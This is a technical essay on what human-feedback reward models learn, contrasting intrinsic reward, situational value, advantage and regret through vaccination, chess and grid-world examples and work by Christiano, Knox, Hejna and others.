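# What Learned Reward Models Represent: The Intrinsic or the Situational Value of Outcomes

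## Two things a rating can mean

A reward model is a function that engineers fit to human judgements of an AI system's behaviour and then use to train the system. People score samples of the behaviour or choose between pairs of them, and further training pushes the system towards behaviour that the function scores highly. The method is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, and developers have used it on simulated robots, video-game players and chatbots. It depends on an assumption about what people express when they rate something, and researchers disagree about which assumption is right.

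Miriam, an example in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025), gets vaccinated against the flu. She finds the injection unpleasant and would never want one for its own sake, but she wants to avoid the flu. De Font-Reaulx points out that a program watching her might well infer, wrongly, that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. If she gives being vaccinated a high rating because she wants to avoid the flu, it is not obvious what a model trained on that rating learns. The rating might represent the value of the injection by itself, which should be slightly negative, or its value given everything she expects from it, which should be clearly positive.

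### States, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning describes the world as a series of states. In each state an agent, which is a program or robot, takes an action that leads to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function gives each state or step a number for what it is worth in itself. The sum of these rewards over time is the return, and training aims for behaviour with the highest expected return.

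Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), use chess as an example. For a player who cares only about winning, the reward is 1 for a won position, −1 for a lost one, and 0 for every other position. Capturing the opponent's queen therefore earns a reward of 0, although it greatly improves the player's chance of winning. The value function reflects that improvement because it measures the total reward expected from a state onwards, assuming the agent plays on in some specified way (usually as well as possible). A position with an extra queen has a value close to 1.

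The advantage of an action is its expected result minus that of the best action available, so the best action always scores zero. If taking the queen has an expected result of 0.8 and a quiet pawn move has 0.5, the capture has an advantage of 0 and the pawn move has an advantage of −0.3.

Reward and value can have opposite signs. The forum post *Reward Function Design* describes a highly addictive drug that people avoid because they don't want to become addicted. Taking the drug has a positive reward but a negative value. Vaccination has a negative reward but a positive value, because it is slightly unpleasant now and has a larger benefit later.

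### From judgements to a goal

The standard method comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Contractors received a one- or two-sentence description of a task and watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a video game. For each pair, they picked the better clip, called the two equal, or said they could not compare them, taking three to five seconds on average. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people compared clips more consistently than they gave absolute scores.

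A neural network then assigns a number to every step, and the numbers for each clip are summed. The difference between the two sums fixes the predicted probability that a rater prefers clip A to clip B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Fitting adjusts the network until its predicted probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Meanwhile the agent trains to maximise the sum of the predicted rewards, and its new behaviour supplies new clips for the raters. With 700 comparisons, agents in eight simulated robotics tasks did nearly as well as agents trained on the tasks' real rewards.

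For chatbots, the rater usually compares two replies to the same prompt. Engineers add a small output layer to a language model so that it produces one number for each reply, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes. They can fit this model to the comparisons, or fit it to ratings by regression so that its output approximates the score a person gave. *HelpSteer2-Preference* compares the two methods on matched data and then combines them. When the model is fitted to comparisons, only differences between scores affect its predictions, so adding the same constant to every reply's score doesn't change them. Miriam's preference for the vaccine over no vaccine therefore shows that the vaccine scores higher, but not whether either option scores above zero.

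Fitting a reward model does not depend on why a rater preferred one thing to another. The model is trained to produce scores that predict the raters' judgements, and engineers then use those scores as the reward in the algorithm. In its comments section, *Reward Function Design* defines a reward function as whatever function is used this way. The definition is useful because it leaves open what the function represents. A reward model's scores can track something closer to a value function or an advantage.

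A learned score can drift towards expected consequences for reasons other than the raters' foresight. Christiano and colleagues found that agents trained on 1,400 comparisons did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. They suggested that the learned function had come to give positive scores to behaviour "typically followed by high reward". Human foresight cannot explain this result, because the comparisons came from a program that picked whichever clip had earned more reward. One plausible explanation is that the network was trained only on which clip had the higher total, and so spread some of the credit for a success onto the steps just before it.

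### Worth in itself and worth in the circumstances

Philosophers have older terms for part of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* defines a thing's intrinsic value as the value it has "in itself" or "for its own sake". Instrumental value is the value a thing has because of its effects on other things. In reinforcement learning, the reward function is meant to contain only intrinsic value, and the algorithm works out instrumental value.

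Human ratings can depend on more than these two, so a broader term is useful. The situational value of an outcome is what it is worth in its circumstances. Circumstances can affect a rating in three ways.

One way an outcome can have value is through its expected consequences. Miriam's vaccination is worth having because she expects it to keep her from getting the flu, so its value is instrumental in the ordinary sense.

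A rating can also depend on the starting point. If Miriam is already immune, the vaccination leaves her no better protected than before, so she might reasonably rate it lower even though she ends up just as safe. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the effect of the starting point with two clips of a speeding car. In one, the car starts in safety and ends up heading straight for a brick wall. In the other, it starts on course for the wall and escapes with a scrape. If only events within the clips count, the first clip scores higher, because the scrape is penalized and the crash hasn't happened yet. Knox and colleagues suspect that their readers will prefer the second clip, as most people surely would. But the example doesn't show whether the starting point or the end state explains that preference, since the preferred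 car both starts in a worse position and ends in a better one.

The last route is through the available alternatives. Suppose a painless nasal spray protects against the flu as well as the injection does. The injection has the same consequences as before for a person with the same starting point, but choosing it is now a mistake. A rater who judges decisions will give that choice a lower rating.

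### The vaccination in numbers

De Font-Reaulx gives a formula for the value of an outcome to a person. He writes r(o) for the intrinsic value of an outcome o, and adds to it the difference that o makes to every other outcome the person cares about:

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

The impact of o on x is the expected value of how x turns out if o happens, minus the expected value of how x turns out if o doesn't happen.

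As an example with invented numbers, suppose the injection has an intrinsic value of −1, flu has a value of −20, and staying well has a value of 0. The risk of flu is 0.4 without the vaccine and 0.1 with it. The expected value from flu is then 0.1 × −20 = −2 with the vaccine and 0.4 × −20 = −8 without it. The impact is −2 − (−8) = 6, and the value of being vaccinated is −1 + 6 = 5.

Now take someone who is already as immune as the vaccine would make her, so her risk is 0.1 either way. The impact is zero and the total is −1. The outcome's intrinsic value is −1 in both cases, but its situational value is 5 in the first case and −1 in the second.

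The probabilities in the formula are the person's own, so two people who dislike needles and flu equally can give different ratings. Someone who believes that the vaccine does nothing will arrive at −1, and someone who believes that it removes all risk will arrive at 7. The probabilities must also concern what the vaccination would cause, not what it would be evidence for. If frail people get vaccinated more often, learning that someone is vaccinated may raise one's estimate of her chance of falling ill, but the vaccine does not cause that higher risk. De Font-Reaulx therefore has the person imagine intervening to set the outcome directly, leaving its causes as they were.

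The formula looks a lot like the value function, and de Font-Reaulx compares them. The value function adds up future rewards without comparing them with what would have happened otherwise. For both women, the expected total from vaccination onwards is −1 − 2 = −3, even though one of them was already immune. Adding the nasal spray, which has an intrinsic value of 0 and gives the same protection, makes the advantage relevant too.

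| Circumstances | Intrinsic value of the injection | Expected total from the injection onwards | Compared with doing nothing | Advantage (compared with the best option) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not immune; injection or nothing | −1 | −3 | 5 | 0 |
| Already immune; injection or nothing | −1 | −3 | −1 | −1 |
| Not immune; spray also available | −1 | −3 | 5 | −1 |

A rater asked how good the injection is could sincerely report any of these numbers, because "good" could refer to any of them.

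### Counting the same benefit twice

The choice among these numbers matters because an agent that plans ahead adds up future consequences by itself. If it is given the intrinsic values, −1 for the injection and −20 for flu, it will calculate −3 for getting vaccinated and −8 for not. It will then arrange the vaccination without having to be told that this is a good idea.

Suppose instead that the reward model has learned Miriam's situational rating of 5 for the vaccination, while still scoring flu at −20. Looking ahead again, the agent finds 5 − 2 = 3 with the vaccine and −8 without, a margin of 11. This margin counts the protection from flu, worth 6, twice, once through Miriam's rating and once through the agent's own forecast.

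Here the mistake is harmless, because the agent overvalues the vaccination but still makes the right choice. It would make the wrong choice if the injection were worse, with an intrinsic value of −9. The vaccine would then not be worth having, and a sensible rater would give it −9 + 6 = −3. The planning agent would take −3 as the reward, add the expected flu of −2, and compare the total of −5 with −8 for not vaccinating. It would go ahead with the vaccination, against the judgement of the person whose rating it learned from.

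Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, call this mixing of reward and value "conflation." The damage can be much worse than one unwanted injection when an agent can collect the misplaced reward repeatedly. The paper also shows why an assistant needs the distinction even when no calculation goes wrong. In its example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste of vegetables, a helpful assistant cooks them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. Likewise, in Miriam's case, an agent that has learned to value the injection for its own sake has little reason to switch when the nasal spray becomes available.

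A score that already includes future consequences is still useful to an agent that doesn't look ahead. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that an agent with accurate advantage scores can simply take the highest-scoring action in each state, without planning. Likewise, an agent that picks the higher score will do nothing (rated 0) rather than give the bad injection (rated −3), as the rater wanted. The error comes from giving such scores to an agent that also looks ahead, because it then counts the future twice. Avoiding the error requires knowing which kind of score the ratings have produced.

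There are four main views on what a rating measures. Christiano and colleagues based their method on the assumption that ratings reflect what outcomes are worth in themselves, so that a rater tends to prefer the clip with more reward. Knox and colleagues hold that ratings measure how good the decisions were, so that a clip rates well when its actions are close to the best available. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose that raters take the value of what they have seen and add the value they expect to follow, based on their own beliefs, whether or not these are correct. A more sceptical view is that worth always depends on context, so there is no context-free reward for a model to recover from the ratings.

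## First view: ratings show what outcomes are worth in themselves

On the first view, a rater adds up the good and bad things that happen in each clip and tends to pick the clip with the higher total. Knox and colleagues call this total the partial return, because it covers only a segment of the agent's behaviour and leaves out rewards that come before or after. If segment A has k steps with rewards r₁ to r_k, its partial return is

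R(A) = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_k

By itself, the formula that turns a network's scores into predicted choices is only a method for fitting the network. It becomes a claim about people if we assume that raters attach their own rewards to each step and choose according to the same formula, with R(A) and R(B) in place of the network's scores.

Suppose segment A has three steps worth 1 each to the rater, and segment B has three steps worth 2, −1 and 0. The partial returns are 3 and 1, so the rater should choose A with probability 1 / (1 + e^−2), or about 0.88. The order of the steps makes no difference, because Christiano and colleagues did not discount later rewards within a segment. Nothing outside the segments matters either, including where the agent started, what else it could have done and what will happen to it next.

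The 12% of choices that favor B make it possible to estimate how much better A is. A rater who always picked the better segment would show only that A is better. Under this model, an 88–12 split implies a gap of about 2, and a more even split implies a smaller gap.

Engineers fit the network by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the network gives a low probability to the choice that the rater actually made:

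loss = −Σ [μ_A ln P(A preferred to B) + μ_B ln P(B preferred to A)]

The sum runs over all the comparisons. If the rater chose A, μ_A is 1 and μ_B is 0. If the rater chose B, the values are reversed, and for a tie both are 0.5. Suppose the network gives A a total of 3 and B a total of 1. If the rater chose A, the comparison adds −ln 0.881, or 0.13, to the loss. If the rater chose B, it adds −ln 0.119, or 2.13, and leads to a much larger change in the scores. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. This lowers the predicted probability of A in the example from 0.88 to 0.84 and limits all predictions to at most 0.95.

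### The case for the view

The best argument for ratings of this kind is that they leave planning to the agent. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, separate learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. The user only evaluates outcomes, and the agent works out which of its earlier actions led to them. If users had to supply values or advantages instead, they would need to know roughly how to do the task well, and an agent that followed their guidance would typically not become much better at it than people are. Leike and colleagues want to leave room for solutions like AlphaGo's move 37, a move in Go that no human would have recommended and that turned the game in the program's favour. Scoring only wins and losses leaves the program free to find such a move, which a rater who scored moves by their expected consequences would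 probably have marked down.

This argument assumes that evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour, which Leike and colleagues claim for many tasks but not all. It also concerns what ratings should contain, and gives no evidence that people actually leave expected consequences out of them.

Another advantage is that engineers would not need to know what raters believe, if raters could set their beliefs aside. In the vaccination example, people gave different ratings because they disagreed about how well the vaccine works. If they reported only the injection's intrinsic value, they would all answer −1, and engineers could pool their answers without asking about their medical opinions. Marklund and Van Roy count this independence from beliefs as a flaw in the model, because they think real choices depend on beliefs.

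A partial return is also simpler to compute, because it requires only the network's outputs. Judging a segment by the quality of its decisions requires an estimate of the best achievable future return, which must be updated whenever the learned reward function changes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) gives this simplicity as one reason the partial-return model remains appealing.

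Engineers can also tell raters what to judge. Christiano and colleagues asked their contractors to select the clip in which better things happen, and told them, "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." For the video games, the instructions said not to worry about how the agent had got into its situation, so raters were to give no credit for spare lives or a more advanced level. If a clip started after the agent had been killed, they were to treat it as average play. Raters were therefore meant to ignore both the expected consequences of what happened in a clip and the situation in which it started.

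Some evidence suggests that people can follow such instructions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people a delivery game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Ten of them also learned to calculate partial returns and practised using them to choose between segments, while ten others served as a control group. Each person then judged 50 pairs of segments, and the partial-return model fitted the trained group's choices significantly better than the control group's. The training also carried over to a second game with different graphics and rewards. Training people to judge the quality of decisions did not carry over, and the researchers suspect that it was too tiring.

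When the researchers fitted a reward function to the choices of the group trained on partial return, however, it led to comparatively poor behaviour. So raters' choices can come closer to what the view describes without yielding a better reward function. The researchers had also taught these raters how many points everything was worth, an advantage that real raters lack.

The 2017 instructions were not entirely consistent with the view either. For a simulated robot called Ant, they made standing upright the first priority and speed only a tiebreaker. Human feedback on this task worked better than feedback from a program that knew the true reward. Christiano and colleagues think this was because the emphasis on posture was useful reward shaping, meaning that it gave the agent a hint about how to succeed. The contractors were therefore scoring a means to an end, as they had been told to.

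Finally, the method has worked in practice. Christiano and colleagues used 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour, to train a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips and land upright, a task whose reward function is hard to write by hand. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons per game. Some agents matched or beat agents trained on the real score, but the Q*bert agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

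Successes such as the backflip don't show whether raters were judging partial returns or decisions. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) points out that if raters judge decisions, a reward function fitted on the partial-return assumption approximates the advantage, and maximising it still leads to the same best behaviour.

### When the assumption does no harm

Even if raters count expected consequences, doing so makes no difference to their choices in some comparisons. In the simplest case, they compare two complete episodes. Nothing follows either episode, so the totals remain 3 and 1.

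What the rater expects to happen afterwards also cancels out if both segments end in the same state. Suppose the rater expects a further 4 from that state. The totals become 7 and 5, the gap is still 2, and the probability of choosing A is still 0.88. The forecast of 4 could be badly wrong without affecting the result, because both totals include the same error.

If raters judge decisions, the segments need to share a starting state as well as an ending. Suppose two complete episodes start in a state where the best possible total is 10. Returns of 3 and 1 fall short of that by 7 and 9, so the gap is again 2. Knox and colleagues show that the two ways of judging always agree when complete episodes share a starting state and chance plays no part. But if the second episode had started where the best possible total was 1, its decisions would have been perfect, and a rater who judged decisions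 would prefer it despite its lower return.

The formal set-up of chatbot training is close to the harmless case. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that it mostly treats a reply as a single decision, which removes most of the difference between the competing models of choice. But a person comparing two replies may still be thinking about what will happen when someone acts on them.

The original video clips lacked this protection. Christiano and colleagues could not reset their simulations to a chosen state, so the clips they compared generally began in different situations. Most clips also ended before the task was finished.

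### The doomed car and the lucky ticket

The partial-return model can make odd predictions when a segment stops too early. In Knox and colleagues' example of the two speeding cars, if a scrape has a reward of −1 and a crash −100, the car still heading for the wall has a partial return of 0, while the one that escapes with a scrape has −1. The model predicts that raters will choose the car that is about to crash 73% of the time.

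A defender could accept this result. In the clips themselves, nothing bad has happened to the doomed car. Other clips will show crashes, raters will mark those down, and an agent that plans ahead will learn to brake before it reaches a wall. A reward of 0 for approaching the wall is correct, just as a reward of 0 for capturing a queen is correct in chess.

I think this reply succeeds as a defence of the goal, but it only helps if raters choose the doomed car, and few people would. If they choose the car that escapes, the network has to be fitted to those choices using only the steps in the two clips. It can give a negative score to driving towards a wall or a positive score to steering away from one. Either way, the reward now includes an expected consequence, and an agent that looks ahead will count it twice. The scores of a network fitted under the partial-return assumption therefore represent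 intrinsic value only if the raters judged the clips by intrinsic value.

The same problem is worse in games that give no reward until the end. In chess, every clip from the middle of a game has a partial return of 0, so the model predicts an even split between any two such clips, even if one shows a player losing a queen for nothing.

A different objection, from Knox and colleagues, is that the partial-return model can favour a bad decision that happens to turn out well, such as buying a lottery ticket. Suppose a ticket costs 1 and has a 1 in 100 chance of winning 50, so buying it loses 0.5 on average. A clip of someone buying a winning ticket has a partial return of 49, and a clip of someone walking past the shop has 0. The model predicts that raters will almost always prefer the purchase.

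The agent needn't conclude that buying tickets is good if the network attaches the high score to winning rather than to buying. Clips of losing tickets will have a partial return of −1, so a planning agent can calculate that a ticket's expected return is 0.01 × 49 + 0.99 × (−1) = −0.5 and decide not to buy one.

But this calculation depends on knowing the size of the prize, which engineers can infer from choices only because raters are occasionally inconsistent. Even at a gap of 10, the formula implies that a rater picks the less valuable outcome only about once in 22,000 choices. With any realistic number of direct comparisons, engineers couldn't tell a gap of 49 from a gap of 490, and at 490 the ticket would be well worth buying. Comparisons with outcomes of intermediate value could help, if engineers think to collect them. Knox and colleagues prove that when raters are perfectly consistent,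 no amount of data is enough for some tasks.

Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training and the design of the rating interface can influence which they judge.

### How far longer segments help

Defenders also have a more practical answer to the car example, which is to show raters a longer clip. If the clip runs for another second, it includes the crash, and the partial return falls to −100. Raters can then judge the crash itself without having to predict it.

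Longer clips take raters more time, however. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more informative per clip but less informative per frame. Raters needed a while just to understand what was happening in very short clips. Beyond a certain length, rating time grew roughly in proportion to clip length, and the researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which this was true.

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, analyse the trade-off for a rater who judges what the segment shows and adds an imperfect estimate of what follows. When such judgements serve to estimate how well an agent is doing, the error is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

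(1 / (1 − γ)) × √(L ln(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) × ν

L is the number of steps in a segment, N is the total number of steps the rater views, and ν is the largest possible error in the rater's estimate of the future. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The first term grows with L because N steps make fewer segments when each segment is longer. The second term shrinks with L because the rater's error then concerns a more distant future. In simulations with a running robot, the best segment length increased with N, as the formula suggests.

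The second term shrinks slowly as segments get longer. If γ is 0.99, about 96% of the rater's error remains with segments of 5 steps, 68% with segments of 40, and 10% with segments of about 230. This reduction comes entirely from discounting, so if later rewards count in full, a wrong forecast adds as much error after a long segment as after a short one, unless the segment reaches the end of the task.

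For many tasks, using longer segments isn't feasible. In driving, for example, Assmus and colleagues note that a person would struggle to compare trajectories that last for hours. *PAWS* (2026) similarly uses short segments of fixed length because it is hard to get reliable preferences over long ones. Longer segments also don't solve the problem with the lottery ticket, since a clip that also shows the winner taking the money home makes the purchase look even better.

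### What current methods keep

Researchers now use the 2017 method mainly as a starting point. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) reports that most methods for learning rewards from preferences still follow it closely, adding only ways to reduce the number of comparisons or train the agent better. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, still sums predicted rewards over each clip and uses the same type of choice formula, but it also trains the network to predict the reasons raters give. Its raters compare clips with the same start, goal and obstacles, which removes one source of ambiguity from the original set-up.

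Researchers agree less about which quantity belongs in the choice formula. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* treats partial return and regret as the two mainstream options, where regret is the total by which a segment falls short of the best behaviour. *PAWS* still compares segments but fits an advantage function to the choices. Assmus and colleagues keep the logistic formula, add expected future reward to each segment's total and use no separate reward model.

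Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that the partial-return model has been successful in practice, although they think it misses how people judge the end of a segment. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute its continued appeal to its simplicity and the amount of research built on it. Those are good reasons for an engineer to use the model, but they aren't evidence about whether it describes what raters do.

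## Second view: ratings measure how good the decisions were

Knox and colleagues measure how good decisions are by regret, the total amount by which a segment falls short of the best behaviour. In their model, a rater tends to prefer the segment with less regret.

Their example is a small grid in which every step gives a reward of −1 and the task ends when the agent reaches a goal. Suppose the agent starts five steps from the goal and takes two steps towards it in one segment and two steps away from it in the other. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts an even split. But the agent needs three more steps after the first segment, for a total of five, and seven more after the second, for a total of nine. The regrets are therefore 0 and 4, and the regret model predicts that raters will choose the first segment with a probability of about 0.98.

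### Regret for a step and for a segment

Let V\*(s) be the highest total reward the agent can expect from state s. Let Q\*(s, a) be the total it can expect if it takes action a in that state and acts as well as possible afterwards. The regret of a single step is

regret(s, a) = V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)

This is the advantage with its sign reversed. The best action has a regret of 0, and every worse action has a positive regret. The regret of a segment is the sum over its steps, and the choice formula has the same shape as before:

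P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(regret of B − regret of A))

If chance plays no part, Q\*(s, a) is the reward for the step plus the best total from the next state. For the agent walking away from the goal, the best total falls from −5 to −6 and then to −7:

- first step: −5 − (−1 − 6) = 2
- second step: −6 − (−1 − 7) = 2

The value of the middle state, −6, enters the first line with a minus sign and the second with a plus sign, so it cancels when the lines are added. The same happens in longer segments, which leaves

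regret of a segment = V\*(first state) − [partial return + V\*(last state)]

In the example, this is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Regret therefore depends on the partial return and also on where the segment starts and ends.

This gives raters something to judge in the middle of a task. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) plots 5,000 samples from a simulated task in which a robot picks an object out of a bin. Most of the reward came when the robot completed the task, whereas regret was spread more evenly across the steps.

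The shorter formula fails when luck matters. In the lottery example, where the best choice is to walk past the shop, it gives buying a winning ticket a regret of −49, which is better than the best decision. The definition using Q\* averages over the possible draws, so buying a ticket has a regret of 0.5 whether it wins or loses. A rater who cares about the outcome might still follow the shorter formula. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat that as a separate preference model called change in expected return.

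### What unlimited choices would reveal

Knox and colleagues also ask which way of judging would be most informative if engineers could choose how their raters judge. Suppose raters follow a preference model exactly and compare every possible pair of segments of a given length, with no limit on repeats. The model is identifiable if their choices are always enough to find a reward function with the same best policies (rules for choosing actions) as the raters' own reward function.

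Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable, meaning that any reward function that reproduces all the raters' choices must lead to the same best behaviour. Regret cannot fall below 0, and it equals 0 only if every action in the segment was among the best available. The segments that raters rank highest are therefore exactly those with zero regret, and they identify the best actions in each state. Any reward function that reproduces the choices must rank the same segments highest. The proof works whether raters are perfectly consistent or sometimes choose the worse segment.

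The partial-return model can fail this test even with unlimited data. Suppose an engineer adds 2 to the reward for every step in the grid, so that each step earns 1 instead of −1. Every two-step segment gains 4, so the differences between segments and the predicted choices stay the same. But the rater wanted the agent to reach the goal, and an agent that earns 1 per step does best by avoiding it, because reaching it ends the task and stops the rewards. If a rater judges by partial return, we can't tell from comparisons of equally long segments which of the two reward functions the rater has in mind.

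Regret-based choices can show whether each step earns a reward of 1. If it did, walking into the goal would be a mistake, and a rater who judges decisions would rate it lower.

Engineers can avoid the problem by making every episode the same length, as Christiano and colleagues did. The constant then adds the same amount to every total. Knox and colleagues suspect this is partly why the practice is common. In their grid tasks, where episodes could end at different times, the partial-return model did extremely badly without a correction. One solution in their 2023 paper is to let segments continue after the task has ended, with a reward of 0 for each extra step, which gives the learned scores a fixed zero point.

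As with the lottery ticket, perfectly consistent choices between outcomes don't reveal the size of a prize. Suppose a safe action gives 0, while a risky one gives −10 or a prize with equal probability. Raters who judge outcomes and never make mistakes will rank the win first, the safe result second and the loss last, whether the prize is 9 or 11. Yet the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is 11. Raters who judge decisions will prefer both clips of the gamble, including the loss, to the safe clip if the prize is 11, and will prefer the safe clip if it is 9. Their choices therefore show whether the gamble is worth taking, even to someone who doesn't know the size of the prize.

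Knox and colleagues also compared the models on limited data, using 100 randomly generated grid tasks. Each model learned from artificial choices generated under its own assumption. The regret model led to near-optimal behaviour more often at every amount of data they tried. Human choices in one such task also fitted the regret model better.

The theorem guarantees the right behaviour, but not that we can recover what outcomes are worth in themselves. Suppose steps towards the goal have no penalty and steps away have a penalty of 2. The best route is the same as when every step has a penalty of 1, and the regrets are still 0 for a step towards the goal and 2 for a step away. A regret-based rater would make identical choices in both cases, so nobody could tell from her choices whether she dislikes every step or only those in the wrong direction.

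The difference would matter if someone opened a shortcut that began with a step in what used to be the wrong direction. An agent that is penalized 1 per step would take the shortcut if it made the journey shorter, but an agent that is penalized 2 for that first step and nothing for the old route would not take it.

### Following a learned advantage

Knox and colleagues (2023) ask what the standard fitting procedure learns if the raters are actually judging regret. These raters choose according to summed advantages, so the step scores that best predict their choices are approximately advantages, even though the engineers call them rewards. In the grid, a step towards the goal would score 0 and a step away −2.

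An agent can follow these scores without planning, by always taking the highest-scoring action. Adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change which action that is. Engineers usually give the scores to an algorithm that does plan ahead. This still produces the best behaviour if the scores are exact advantages, but errors in the learned scores can change that behaviour. Knox and colleagues think this may explain why the 2017 method works so well even though, in their view, it describes raters poorly. They interpret the reward models of chatbots in the same way.

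Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, dispense with the separate scores and train the policy directly. They use a version of reinforcement learning that gives the agent a bonus for keeping its actions varied. In this setting, the advantage and the best policy are linked by

A\*(s, a) = α log π\*(a | s)

Here π\*(a | s) is the probability that the best policy takes action a in state s, and α sets the size of the bonus. Hejna and colleagues replace the advantages in the choice formula with the log-probabilities, then adjust the policy until it predicts the raters' choices.

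For example, suppose α is 1, there is no discounting, and the current policy gives each of the two steps towards the goal a probability of 0.8 and each of the two steps away a probability of 0.1. The products are 0.64 and 0.01, so the predicted probability that a rater prefers the segment towards the goal is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.01), or about 0.98. If raters choose that segment less often, training lowers the policy's probabilities for those steps. The constant-shift problem does not arise, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1.

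Given unlimited regret-based choices, the method provably finds the best policy. Hejna and colleagues tested it on six simulated robot-arm tasks. When the robot received exact positions and each segment appeared in only one comparison, the method beat earlier ones on five of the six tasks. With camera images, it did about as well as the main alternative on most tasks, while training 1.6 times faster and using less than a quarter as many parameters.

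A program that estimated regret made the choices in those tests, so the results show how the method performs when its assumption holds. With 100 or 500 human comparisons, the method was clearly the best on one of four simulated locomotion datasets and far behind on another. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the labelling caused the bad result, because a single person did it using rules planned in advance.

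Later papers build on this view. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) presents contrastive preference learning as an answer to the criticism that partial return misdescribes human preferences. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) extends regret to language models, including feedback on intermediate reasoning steps.

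### Better than what?

Knox and colleagues define regret by comparing each action with the best one, assuming that the agent will act perfectly afterwards. Cho and colleagues object that this treats every segment as though the best possible agent had produced it. They instead measure the shortfall using what the actual agent can expect to achieve after the action.

The two definitions can rank the same decisions differently. Suppose a driver can choose between the motorway, which should take 30 minutes, and the back roads, which take 40, but always misses the motorway exit and so takes 50 minutes that way. Under Knox and colleagues' definition, taking the back roads has a regret of 10, while joining the motorway has a regret of 0 because the mistake comes later, at the exit. Under Cho and colleagues' definition, joining the motorway already has a regret of 20, so the back roads are the better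 choice for this driver.

Cho and colleagues therefore label each segment with the policy that produced it. Without the label, if the motorway leads to both good and bad results, a learning algorithm may attribute the difference to chance. Their method did better than earlier ones on simulated robot tasks. However, it describes people accurately only if raters know how the agent usually behaves, which a short clip may not show.

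When people do know the agent's habits, that knowledge can affect their ratings. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. The dog behaved accordingly in the first two rounds of training. In the third, every dog took the "alright" route, which avoids the green squares but is longer than necessary.

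Participants rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50. For the first step of the third round, the average rating was 9.8 if the dog had previously been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. The step and its regret compared with the best route were the same in all three groups, so a fixed standard cannot explain why one group praised the step and the others punished it.

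MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that feedback resembles an advantage, which is how much better an action is than what the learner currently tends to do. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. The middle action's advantage is about 1 if the learner nearly always takes the worst action, and about −1 if it nearly always takes the best. Once the learner has adopted an action, that action's advantage falls to 0, so trainers can gradually stop praising it.

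This explains the praise for the formerly bad dog, but not all of the data. The alright dog did what it had always done, so its step should have scored about 0, but it scored −18.3. Perhaps participants were comparing the dog with both its past behaviour and the route they wanted it to learn.

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) on this idea. It raises or lowers the probability of recent actions in proportion to the trainer's feedback. They used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends COACH to deep neural networks. Shah, Halpern and colleagues found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) that the original algorithm can settle on worse behaviour because it ignores discounting. They proved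 that a corrected version converges whether trainers report immediate reward, advantage over the current policy, or the correctness of an action. Engineers using it may not need to know which of the three a trainer is reporting, provided the trainer is consistent.

A moving standard is a bigger problem for scores than for choices. If a rater compares the middle action with the worst one in the same state, the middle action is better by 1 no matter what the learner usually does.

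### Can raters recognise the best behaviour?

The regret model assumes that raters can tell good decisions from bad ones. When a chess player gives up her queen to force a win a few moves later, the sacrifice has a regret of 0, but a novice may mistake it for a blunder. An agent that follows scores fitted to the novice's choices will not make such a sacrifice. AlphaGo's move 37 illustrated this danger.

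Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is less accurate where raters have less expertise. They reply that many imitation learning methods similarly assume that people can demonstrate behaviour that is close to the best. They also designed the delivery game in their human study to make the assumption partly false. Participants could easily spot bad driving but would have struggled to work out the best route from most positions. The regret model still predicted their choices better than the partial return model did.

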